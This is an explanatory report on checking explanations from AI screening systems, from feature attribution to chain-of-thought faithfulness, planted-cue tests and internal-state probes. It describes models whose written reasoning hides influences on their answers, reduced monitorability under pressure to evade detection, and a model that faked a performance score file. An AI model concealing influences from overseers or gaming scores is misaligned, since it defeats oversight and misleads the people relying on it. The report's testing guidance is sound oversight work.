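Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of inputs. Four inputs have 16 combinations and twenty have over a million, so software has to estimate the values for anything as large as an image. Gradient-based methods instead use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. Gradients are less informative when the score is near 1, because it flattens out there. A ship with a total of 6 scores 0.998, and a small change to any input barely moves that score, even if those inputs are the only reason it is high.

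Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by starting from a baseline input x′, moving in a straight line to the real input x, and adding up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The shares add up to the difference between the outputs at those two points. With a ship that has none of the four features as the baseline, the vessel's shares are 0.28, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.06. Before rounding, each is within 0.003 of its Shapley value. The line passes through ships with half an intercept match, which cannot exist. This doesn't cause problems in a model this smooth, but a neural network may give odd outputs at such points.

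For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. The formula multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that is already black gets no credit, however much it affected the network's output. If a classifier recognizes a ship by its black hull against bright water, a black baseline leaves the hull out of the explanation.

The original integrated gradients paper claimed that the method was the only one with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, set out stricter lists of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes an attribution should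 state them. At a minimum, an agency should record the method and baseline with each attribution it stores.

### When inputs overlap

Deleting inputs one at a time works for the vessel's score because each input adds its own amount. Suppose instead that the agency buys a second satellite feed of transponder signals, and the model adds 2.0 if either feed shows a gap. Deleting either feed alone doesn't change the score, because the other still triggers the 2.0. A tester who deletes inputs one at a time would conclude that transponder gaps played no part, yet deleting both feeds lowers the score to 0.27. Testers can avoid this mistake by deleting related inputs together, but they first have to notice that the inputs are related.

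Shapley values avoid that mistake by giving each feed half the credit. Splitting the credit can also mislead, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would remove the full 4. If one of them were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

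Inputs can also be correlated in the world without the model treating them as substitutes. Deleting one may then create a case that never occurs, such as a ship whose crew was overheard planning to switch off the transponder but whose transponder stayed on. A neural network has not been trained on such ships, so the tester can learn little about how it handles real ships from its score for this one.

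One way round this is to replace the deleted input with the value expected from the remaining inputs. Statisticians call the result a conditional value, and they call the version that ignores the correlation an interventional value. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. The difference can be legally important. Suppose the agency records crew nationality but the invented model gives it a weight of zero. Suspicious port histories occur in 20 per cent of all ships, but in 80 per cent of ships with crews of one nationality. With interventional values, a ship with a suspicious port history and a crew of that nationality gets 1.2 for port history and nothing for nationality. With conditional values it gets 0.75 for port history and 0.45 for nationality, because ships with crews of that nationality are more likely to have suspicious port histories.

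A reviewer needs both figures, because an agency lawyer could cite the interventional one to show that the model does not use nationality, while the shipowner's lawyer could cite the conditional one to show that port history partly stands in for nationality.

### Saliency maps for images

For an image classifier, the explanation is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels an attribution method credits with the result. *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on detecting nuclear explosions, describes a case that shows why these explanations need checking. A program that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves failed on new photographs. Because most of the husky pictures were taken indoors and most of the wolf pictures outdoors, the program had learned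 to sort backgrounds. A faithful saliency map would have highlighted the background, but an unfaithful one might have highlighted the animal simply because its outline stands out.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods produce maps that depend little on what a network has learned. They tested several networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those from a properly trained network. Maps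 that depend on what a network has learned should change in both tests.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a related method, guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that needs neither a model nor training data. Integrated gradients had mixed results. After the researchers randomized the top layers, the signed ranking of pixels had almost no correlation with the original, but the outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible, so an analyst who judged the map by eye could easily have taken it for a sound explanation.

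Those results are now eight years old, and later work has qualified them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's outcome depends on the images. With pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Researchers still use the 2018 procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, found that randomized weights produced very different maps, and inferred that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that inference, because a map that changes with the weights may still highlight pixels the model didn't use. An agency can use the test to reject a method, and should run it on its own classifier and its own kind of imagery.

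### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Because any one explanation method might be wrong, one precaution is to run several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then compared six methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

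On news articles, most pairs of methods had fewer than one in ten of their 11 highest-ranked words in the same position. On defendants, with only seven features to rank, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in negatively correlated orders for several people. On photographs, two methods that work on whole regions of a picture had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

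The methods that agreed consistently were closely related. For example, SmoothGrad matched plain gradients on the defendant data, but SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. The paper's most quoted figure is that 86 per cent of respondents used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This represents 12 of the 14 people who said they had encountered such disagreements at work.

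Developers can reduce disagreement between explanation methods by making agreement one of the model's training objectives, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The paper does not claim that the agreed explanation is correct, and an agency that used this technique could not cite the resulting agreement as evidence that it is.

Tests of which explanation is more faithful can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight and proved that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third, infidelity, measures how far an explanation's numbers are from the changes in score when someone alters the input. Their proof uses a model with four on/off inputs and three rival explanations of a single output. One explanation gives exactly the fall in score from deleting each input, so its infidelity result is perfect.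 It ranks last on both other tests because its two top-ranked inputs have less effect as a pair than other pairs do.

This cannot happen with the vessel, because its model only adds up the contributions of its inputs. The intercept match and the transponder gap are the most important pair whether the tester deletes them or keeps them. In models whose inputs interact, the tester has to choose between deleting and keeping. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation claims and what its reader will use it for. An officer deciding what to double-check needs to know which single error would clear the ship, so deletion suits her. A court asking whether the stated grounds justified the detention is closer to asking whether those grounds were sufficient, which the tester checks by keeping only those inputs.

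### When the agency explains itself

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that after-the-fact explanations can be useful in cooperative settings, where the person explaining and the person listening want the same thing. They argue that such explanations are not useful in adversarial settings, such as when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may challenge it, because the provider chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, and can defend each choice as reasonable.

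Their experiments show how much freedom this gives. On a standard set of German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On medical data, two kinds of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their explanations for the same case could differ. In another medical example, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. Researchers have also repeatedly shown that providers can manipulate such explanations.

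When an agency explains a flag to its own screening officer, the setting is mostly cooperative, since both want to find smugglers. It becomes adversarial when an inspector general investigates a wrongful detention or the shipowner goes to court. Suppose jamming turned out to have caused the transponder gap, and nobody had checked for it. The agency could choose the average ship in the strait as its baseline and report that the gap contributed only 0.2 of 4.3. The arithmetic would be right and the baseline defensible, but the reader would think the mistake hardly mattered.

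Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should test it directly and ignore the explanations that come with it. A cleared reviewer could submit pairs of invented ships that differ only in crew nationality or only in the transponder gap, and could choose the comparison fleet herself. The shipowner cannot query the model. Bank customers can compare their refusals and look for patterns, but this is far harder for people who may not know that a model flagged them.

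They even call the explanations useless once an examiner has this access, which seems too strong for national security oversight. A reviewer with thousands of flags to sample needs somewhere to start, and a recorded reason commits the agency to a claim that she can test by deleting the cited input. She also needs to know what the officer was told, even if it was wrong, to judge whether the officer acted reasonably. But she should treat the reason as the agency's claim and look elsewhere for evidence about the model.

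Bordt and colleagues accept that repeated dealings can make explanations more honest, provided that the listener can test them. An agency might argue that this applies to it because, unlike a bank dealing with one customer, it faces the same inspector general every year and would lose credibility by misleading her. But to test the explanations, she would again need access to the model and staff to use it, which many oversight bodies lack.

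### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. A reviewer who has the vessel model's weights, for example, needs no attribution method. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP for complex models, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Bordt and colleagues also favour interpretable models where society is unwilling to give the organization using the system any discretion, though they knew of no research on how such models hold up in adversarial settings.

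For data in tables, it is often doubtful that simple models are less accurate, which is the standard objection to using them. Krishna and colleagues happened to train both simple and opaque models for their experiments. On the defendant data, logistic regression, the same type of model as the invented one, was right 84 per cent of the time, and so was a neural network. On the loan data, logistic regression was right 74 per cent of the time and the neural network 70 per cent. Two small datasets do not settle the matter, but an agency that wants an opaque model for a table of shipping records should have to show that a readable one performs worse.

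Images, signals and text rarely allow a readable model. A single pixel means nothing on its own, and a list of weights for a million pixels would be no easier to read than a neural network. For signals, *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Robust and Explainable Analysis* (2023) used a neural model to classify the radio emissions that electronic devices give off unintentionally, and explained the model with integrated gradients. At PNNL, Emily Mace looks for possible nuclear activity among thousands of signals by their pulse shape, timing, duration and origin. A readable model could use those features, but the laboratory describes her way of weighing them as hard to replicate artificially. The reasons that language models write about text need separate checks.

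The problem is worse when data are scarce, as they are for nuclear explosions. In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), the scientist Mark Greaves said that a system must at least produce explanations, so that experts can check its conclusions and make up for gaps in its training. He was describing a cooperative setting, where imperfect explanations can still help an expert find a fault.

A partial solution is to have an opaque network turn images or intercepts into a few named findings, which a readable model then combines. The reviewer can then read the final step and test each finding separately, such as by checking a sample of "intercept matches" against the original communications. She would still have to ask which baseline the agency used, because both columns of shares in the table above came from a model in which she could read every weight.

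## Checking the reasons a language model writes

A language model can write reasons for its own recommendations, so an agency can get reasons without using an attribution method. Suppose the agency in the invented example replaces its four-weight scoring model with a language model that reads a file on each vessel and writes a short memo. One memo recommends an inspection because the ship's transponder gap coincided with a meeting offshore. The file also contains an email from a section chief who suspects the ship's owner. The memo may give the real basis for the recommendation, or the recommendation may have depended on the email, which the memo doesn't mention.

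This can happen because a language model does much of its work without writing it down. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it runs a long calculation through many layers of numbers, and only the token appears as text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without writing "spider". Researchers found a pattern for "spider" inside the network and replaced it with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to 6, which shows that the answer depended on a step Claude hadn't written.

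Even researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers that use chain of thought and found that 17 of 27 on autonomous systems and 16 of 42 on medical AI presented it as a way to interpret the model.

### Three texts, and who can read them

An officer might see any of three texts under the heading "model's reasoning". The first is the raw chain of thought, which the model writes before the answer and uses as input for it, so this text can affect the answer. The second is a provider's summary, which is a shortened version of the raw chain of thought. The third is an explanation the model gives afterwards in reply to a new question, such as "Why did you recommend this?" This explanation cannot have helped to produce the recommendation, because the model had already made it.

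Most customers of commercial models cannot read the raw text of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns it. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but many current Claude models leave it out unless the customer asks. Several of these models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw text hidden and a summary available on request.

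In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who "in rare cases" needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* referred users of Amazon's cloud service who needed it to their account teams. It is unclear whether either offer extends to newer models. A government contract could also give an agency more access than the commercial documentation describes, but no terms on this point appear to be public.

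OpenAI's hosted models do not offer their raw chain of thought, but its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can return it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to do this.

| Text | Hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Open-weight model on the agency's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Hidden, barring a special arrangement | Readable |
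| Provider's summary | Available on request | None, unless the agency makes its own |
| Explanation requested afterwards | Available, though some Claude models may refuse to reproduce internal reasoning | Available |

A summary of the model's reasoning adds a second source of error. If the summary doesn't mention the section chief's email, the original reasoning may not have mentioned it either, or the summarizing model may have left it out. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't check this without the original. Claude's responses also include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which an agency can store but neither it nor its inspector general can read. OpenAI's customers can at least see how many tokens of reasoning the model used, which shows whether there was much text to summarize.

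An explanation requested after a model has written a memo is easy to obtain but hard to trust. In a new session, the model has only the file and the finished memo to work from. It could explain a human analyst's memo just as fluently, and a tester can show this by giving it one. In the original session, the model may have more to draw on. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and then asked the model about its internal state. The paper concludes that current models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness". But an officer cannot tell which parts of an explanation draw on this ability and which are merely plausible, so she should treat the whole explanation as a claim to check.

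### The planted-cue test

A tester could delete an input to the vessel scoring model and recompute the score. But a language model's file may hold dozens of documents, and nobody knows in advance which ones affected the memo. In the planted-cue test, the tester therefore adds a known influence and checks whether the model's reasons mention it.

Suppose the agency has 1,000 invented vessel files. The tester runs each one as it is, then again with an added line that reads "the section chief thinks this owner is a smuggler". In 200 files, the recommendation changes from clearance to inspection. The tester sets the other 800 aside because the line didn't change the recommendation, so there was no influence to report. Of the 200 sets of reasons for the changed recommendations, 60 (30 per cent) mention the section chief's opinion. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 6 percentage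 points, so the true rate is probably between 24 and 36 per cent.

Chance can distort that figure, because a language model may answer differently each time and some recommendations would have changed without the cue. If the tester runs the original files a second time and 40 of the 1,000 switch to inspection, then about 40 of the 200 changes were probably due to chance. The rate among the remaining 160 is closer to 38 per cent. The margin is also correct only if the 1,000 cases are separate. If the files describe 50 ships in 20 ways each, the results for the same ship will tend to be similar and the true margin will be wider.

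The tester also has to decide what counts as a mention. A memo might note the section chief's opinion in passing and then justify the inspection on other grounds. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, set a stricter standard, under which the reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the cue. They also calculate how often a cue affects the answer without any such statement:

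unstated influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state it)

If all 60 mentions meet the stricter standard, and we ignore chance changes, the cue has a hidden influence on 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent, of all files in the invented example. This figure can matter more than the mention rate. Suppose a rival model changed its recommendation in only 20 of the 1,000 files and never mentioned the cue. Its mention rate would be zero, but the hidden influence would affect only 2 per cent of files, so the agency would have good reason to prefer it.

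Reading thousands of transcripts takes too long, so researchers usually have another language model score them, and the choice of scorer affects the result. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 points apart, about twice the statistical margin in the vessel example. Gema and colleagues scored every transcript with two models from different companies. Agreement between the two scorers was about 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and one gave higher mention rates for every model tested, although the main findings held with either.

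### Limits of the test

A mention rate measures how often the reasons mention one known influence, so a rate of 30 per cent does not mean that 30 per cent of memos are faithful. Even a model that always mentioned the section chief's opinion might never mention that it relied on an outdated database label. The test also does not measure whether the other reasons in the memo had any effect.

A model may also mention a cue without discounting it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in 51 cases. It followed the hint about 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. A statement such as "the section chief suspects the owner, but I considered the evidence independently" could easily reassure an officer for no good reason.

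*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, the section chief's opinion might lead the model to examine the ownership records more closely, and those records might then support an inspection. If the model cited only the records, its reasons would be true but incomplete. They might be enough for the screening officer, who needs to know whether the records are right, but an inspector general would still want to know why this owner got closer scrutiny than others.

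Some unfaithful reasoning involves no cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for answers that models reached through illogical shortcuts without saying so. Human checkers confirmed shortcuts in answers to 2 of 172 questions for DeepSeek R1, and 13 of 69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. When researchers asked Claude in a separate session to check the steps, it flagged an illogical one in all 13. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But Claude also raised 40 false alarms on the same 69 questions, so the result is weak evidence of awareness. An agency that used this check would spend most of its time reviewing sound reasoning.

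### Results on older models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young describes it, they gave models questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added a biasing feature, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or an answer attributed to an expert. The feature systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticizes how people use this result, but accepts that it rules out the simple picture in which a model reasons in writing from the question and its answer depends only on that reasoning.

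Those models wrote out their reasoning in response to a prompt. Later "reasoning models" learn in training to write at length before answering, which might have made their reasoning more complete. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from general-knowledge and graduate science exams. The hints included a user's suggested answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and information the model should not have had. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer explanations were not more trustworthy.

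Newer models have superseded all of these, so agencies should not apply the percentages to what they buy today. Rates also vary widely between models. Young gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions, and the rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

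How often a model reports a cue also depends on the type of cue. Young found that models mentioned a user's suggested answer about 54 per cent of the time. He also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an agency that planted only suspicious-looking cues would overestimate how often its model reports cues in general. The section chief's email looks like ordinary, helpful context, the kind of cue DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever reported.

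### Results from 2026

Most planted-cue tests put the cue in the user's question, but an AI agent that investigates a vessel gets most of its information from searches and retrieved files. Gema and colleagues designed their test around this difference. They wrote scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave models evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or records, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. To focus on answers that the cue had probably shaped, they counted a case only if the model took no firm position without the cue.

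All 15 open-weight models in the study acknowledged the cue's influence less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. All 15 also acknowledged the influence less often when they had to infer the cue. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain these results, because when the researchers asked 11 of the models directly which view the material expressed, each was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

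They also tried to close the gap with instructions. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap on seven of the 15, but sometimes only because the reasoning became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had no reliable effect. An agency therefore cannot assume that adding an instruction such as "disclose everything that influenced you" to the prompt will work.

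The study concerns models' deference to a user's opinions. Intelligence analysts have long worried about a similar problem in human work, where an assessment drifts towards what its readers want to hear. An agent that reads an office's email before writing an assessment faces the study's hardest condition, because its superiors' views reach it in raw form through a tool. The study does not measure intelligence work directly, and the researchers inserted the tool's results themselves instead of letting the models choose what to search for.

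Officers who see only the finished memo will miss even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced the answers of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the hint appeared in the raw reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. The answer disclosed the hint in only about a third of cases. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, two of the three commercial models, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not mention the misleading hint in any of the 100 cases, although both usually followed it.

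The most recent evidence on a leading commercial model comes from its developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's "monitorability" is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well someone can infer what a model did from the text it produced, a looser standard than faithfulness and close to what a reviewer needs. The overview bases its warning largely on tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to escape detection. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

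OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers ordinary conditions, which are more relevant to a screening memo. OpenAI gave a second model Astra's reasoning and had it answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted change had influenced the answer. Astra scored lower than its predecessor at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less. Its reasoning was often short, and sometimes empty, and left out evidence the second model needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

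The gap did not close everywhere. On a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the planted material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a seemingly independent rationale. Similarly, the memo in the earlier example appeared to rest on the ship's movements alone, although the section chief's email had influenced it. Yet Astra's final answers to the same health questions cited the planted material more often than its predecessor's did, so the answers had become more informative while the reasoning had become less so. An agency therefore cannot assume that either the reasoning or the final answer is always the better one to check.

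OpenAI ran these tests on raw reasoning, which its commercial customers cannot read. The tests did not measure how well the summaries given to customers would perform, and a summary could hardly reveal an influence that the raw reasoning left out.

Later models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers several times, which allows more calculation before each token. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because they expect other companies to extend the technique until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called on Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

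### When a model needs to write to solve the problem

In 2025, several researchers replied that planted-cue tests made written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can follow a cue such as "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write any reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a test with cues that were harder to use. When a model needed written reasoning to use a cue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. A later METR post (2025) describes a Google DeepMind paper that similarly concludes that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

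The reply is convincing for the tasks it covers. Suppose the invented agent has to establish that a vessel's new owner is a front for its old one by tracing three shell companies through two registers and comparing dates. If the model cannot do this without writing out its reasoning, the companies and dates will probably appear there, and a reviewer can follow the steps. She should still check why the agent chose to investigate this owner, because that choice may have required no reasoning.

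A model's written reasoning is often a poor check on intelligence summaries, because a model can condense ten short reports without extended reasoning. The errors that matter may be small, such as dropping the word "unconfirmed" or putting the section chief's favoured theory first. Neither change requires several steps of reasoning, so the text may contain no trace of what influenced the summary. Written reasoning is more likely to be useful for checking a long assessment that weighs conflicting sources, though even there only the difficult inferences have to appear.

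Target recommendations also combine tasks that require calculation, such as estimating when a convoy will reach a bridge, with tasks that may not, such as matching a building to a category on a list. When matching a building, a model could adopt a wrong label in a single step. If outdated data labelled a building as military, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab, a model could repeat the label and then write several sensible paragraphs about the site's military value. The label would not look like reasoning, even though the recommendation depended on it.

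An agency can find out which of its tasks METR's result applies to by running the same files with the model's reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. If the recommendations stay the same and are just as accurate, the model did not need the written reasoning, and METR's result is no reason to trust it. If accuracy falls sharply, the model probably did need it. Customers cannot turn reasoning off in some commercial models, so the comparison is rougher for those. With an open-weight model, a tester can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Young describes a 2023 study that ran these tests on Claude models and found that the effect varied considerably by task.

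### Evidence from inside the model

A tester with access to the network can look inside it for influences that leave no trace in the text. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for this called the Jacobian lens. The lens translates a model's internal state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the calculation. At layer ℓ of the network, the model's state at a given token is a long list of numbers, hℓ. Researchers measure how a small change in those numbers would affect the final layer at that token and every later one, then average the effect over a thousand varied prompts:

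Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying hℓ by Jℓ estimates the final state that hℓ tends to lead to. The model's output step then uses this estimate to score every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form the list. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt and keeps the model's general tendency to put a concept into words.

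In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and the word "manipulation" appeared in the list as it typed the false values. If a researcher applied the lens to the invented memo, it might show "smuggler" while the model reads the section chief's email. That would only be a correlation, so to test whether the "smuggler" pattern affected the recommendation, the researcher would replace it with another pattern, as Anthropic did with "spider" and "ant", and see whether the recommendation changed.

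Such evidence is useful because it does not depend on what the model writes, but it is incomplete. The paper calls the lens "an imperfect tool" that only approximates the underlying structure. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would probably miss "transponder gap" as a unit. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The words it produces also need interpretation. Anthropic took "realistic", which appeared as Opus 4.6 decided to edit the file, as a likely sign that the model meant the false data to look plausible, but the word alone does not establish that.

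Much of a model's processing bypasses the patterns that the lens detects, which is a more serious limit for security work. When Anthropic removed those patterns, Claude could still classify the tone of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and pull facts from a passage about as well as before. But it could do almost no multi-step reasoning, and its summaries were worse than those of a much smaller model. The lens may therefore reveal something about how a model wrote an intelligence summary but little about how it assigned a building to a target category. In either case, finding no suspicious words would not rule out a problem.

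A researcher has to calculate gradients through the network to build the lens and read the network's internal states to use it. Both require access to the weights, or a provider willing to do the work. A customer who only receives text from a hosted model cannot use the lens, even if the text includes a summary of the reasoning, but an agency that runs an open-weight model can. Anthropic has released code and a demonstration on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. The agency would still need specialist staff, and its findings about an open model would not apply to a different commercial one.

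A customer of a hosted model would have to ask the vendor to run the analysis or let a cleared outside expert do it. If the vendor runs it, the vendor chooses the prompts, the layers and the words to report, which gives it the kind of discretion that Bordt and colleagues warned about. A contract could reduce this discretion by letting the agency supply the files and specify the comparisons in advance.

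### Acceptance testing and wording

Before it accepts a model, an agency can run a useful test without access to the model's weights or raw reasoning, by planting cues in the input and deleting evidence from it.

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the reasoning setting, and test the same text that officers will read. If they will see a summary, the tester should score the summary.
2. Plant cues where they would occur in real work, such as a superior's email, a retrieved report or an outdated database label. Include helpful-looking cues as well as improper ones, and leave some for the model to infer.
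3. Set the pass marks before running anything. The agency might require a mention rate of at least 90 per cent at the bottom of the margin of error, and unstated influence in no more than 2 per cent of files, for every type of cue. These marks are invented, and the right ones depend on what a mistake would cost.
4. Run each file several times with and without the cue to measure how often the answer changes by chance.
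5. Have two different models score the results, and have people read a sample, including cases on which the scorers disagree.
6. Repeat the test whenever the vendor or the agency changes the version, the prompt or the reasoning setting. Astra was better than its predecessor in many respects, but its reasoning was less informative.

The hypothetical model that mentioned the cue in 60 of its 200 changed answers fails. Suppose a later version also changes its answer in 200 of the 1,000 files but mentions the cue in 190 of them. Its rate is 95 per cent, plus or minus 3 points, and the cue changes its answer without being mentioned in only 1 per cent of files, so it passes for that type of cue. But the cue still changes a fifth of its recommendations, which may be a reason to reject the model no matter how often it mentions the cue.

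A pass concerns the model's general record, so for an important decision the tester can also check the single case by deleting the evidence the memo cites and running the file again. Suppose the model recommends inspecting the vessel in 18 of 20 runs with the full file, in 6 of 20 without the report of the offshore meeting, and in 18 of 20 without the section chief's email. These results directly support the memo's stated reason and suggest that the email made little difference. As with overlapping inputs to a scoring model, the tester should delete related documents together, such as two reports of the same meeting.

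A rationale should state that the model recommended an inspection because of the offshore meeting only if a deletion test on that vessel supports the claim. Otherwise, it should present the reasons as text the model wrote and include how well such text has performed. If the test fails, the officer has to base the decision on evidence she checked herself.

| Test result | Wording for the invented vessel |
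|---|---|
| Pass | "The model recommended inspection and cited an offshore meeting. In tests, this version mentioned 95 per cent of the planted influences that changed its answers. This does not prove that the meeting produced this recommendation." |
| Fail | "The model recommended inspection. In tests, its written reasons often omitted influences that changed its answers, so this decision does not rely on them. The officer checked the following records and relied on those." |
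| No test | "The model recommended inspection and cited an offshore meeting. Nobody has tested whether its written reasons match what produces its recommendations." |

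## Writing the explanation for the operator

An operator reads a rationale because she has to act on it, by boarding a ship, stopping a traveller or sending an assessment to a minister. Each extra line takes time to read, so the writer should include an item only if leaving it out would lead to a recognizable mistake. Six items pass that test for the invented vessel.

One is the output itself, worded as a recommendation to inspect a named ship. Calling the ship a "suspected smuggler" would turn a ranking into an accusation, and an officer might then treat the crew as suspects.

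She also needs the evidence, with a source and a date for each piece. Without the date, she may act on a record that has been wrong for years, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab. She needs the source because she may otherwise count one fact twice. If the port history is suspicious only because the intercepted conversation mentioned that port, two of the ship's four inputs depend on the same conversation.

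A statement of uncertainty keeps the operator from trusting the model's flag too much or too little. If she knows what would change the result, she will check the transponder gap before spending an hour on the ship's sale. With a list of known failure conditions, she knows not to rely on the model where it works badly, such as in a strait where jamming blocks most transponder signals.

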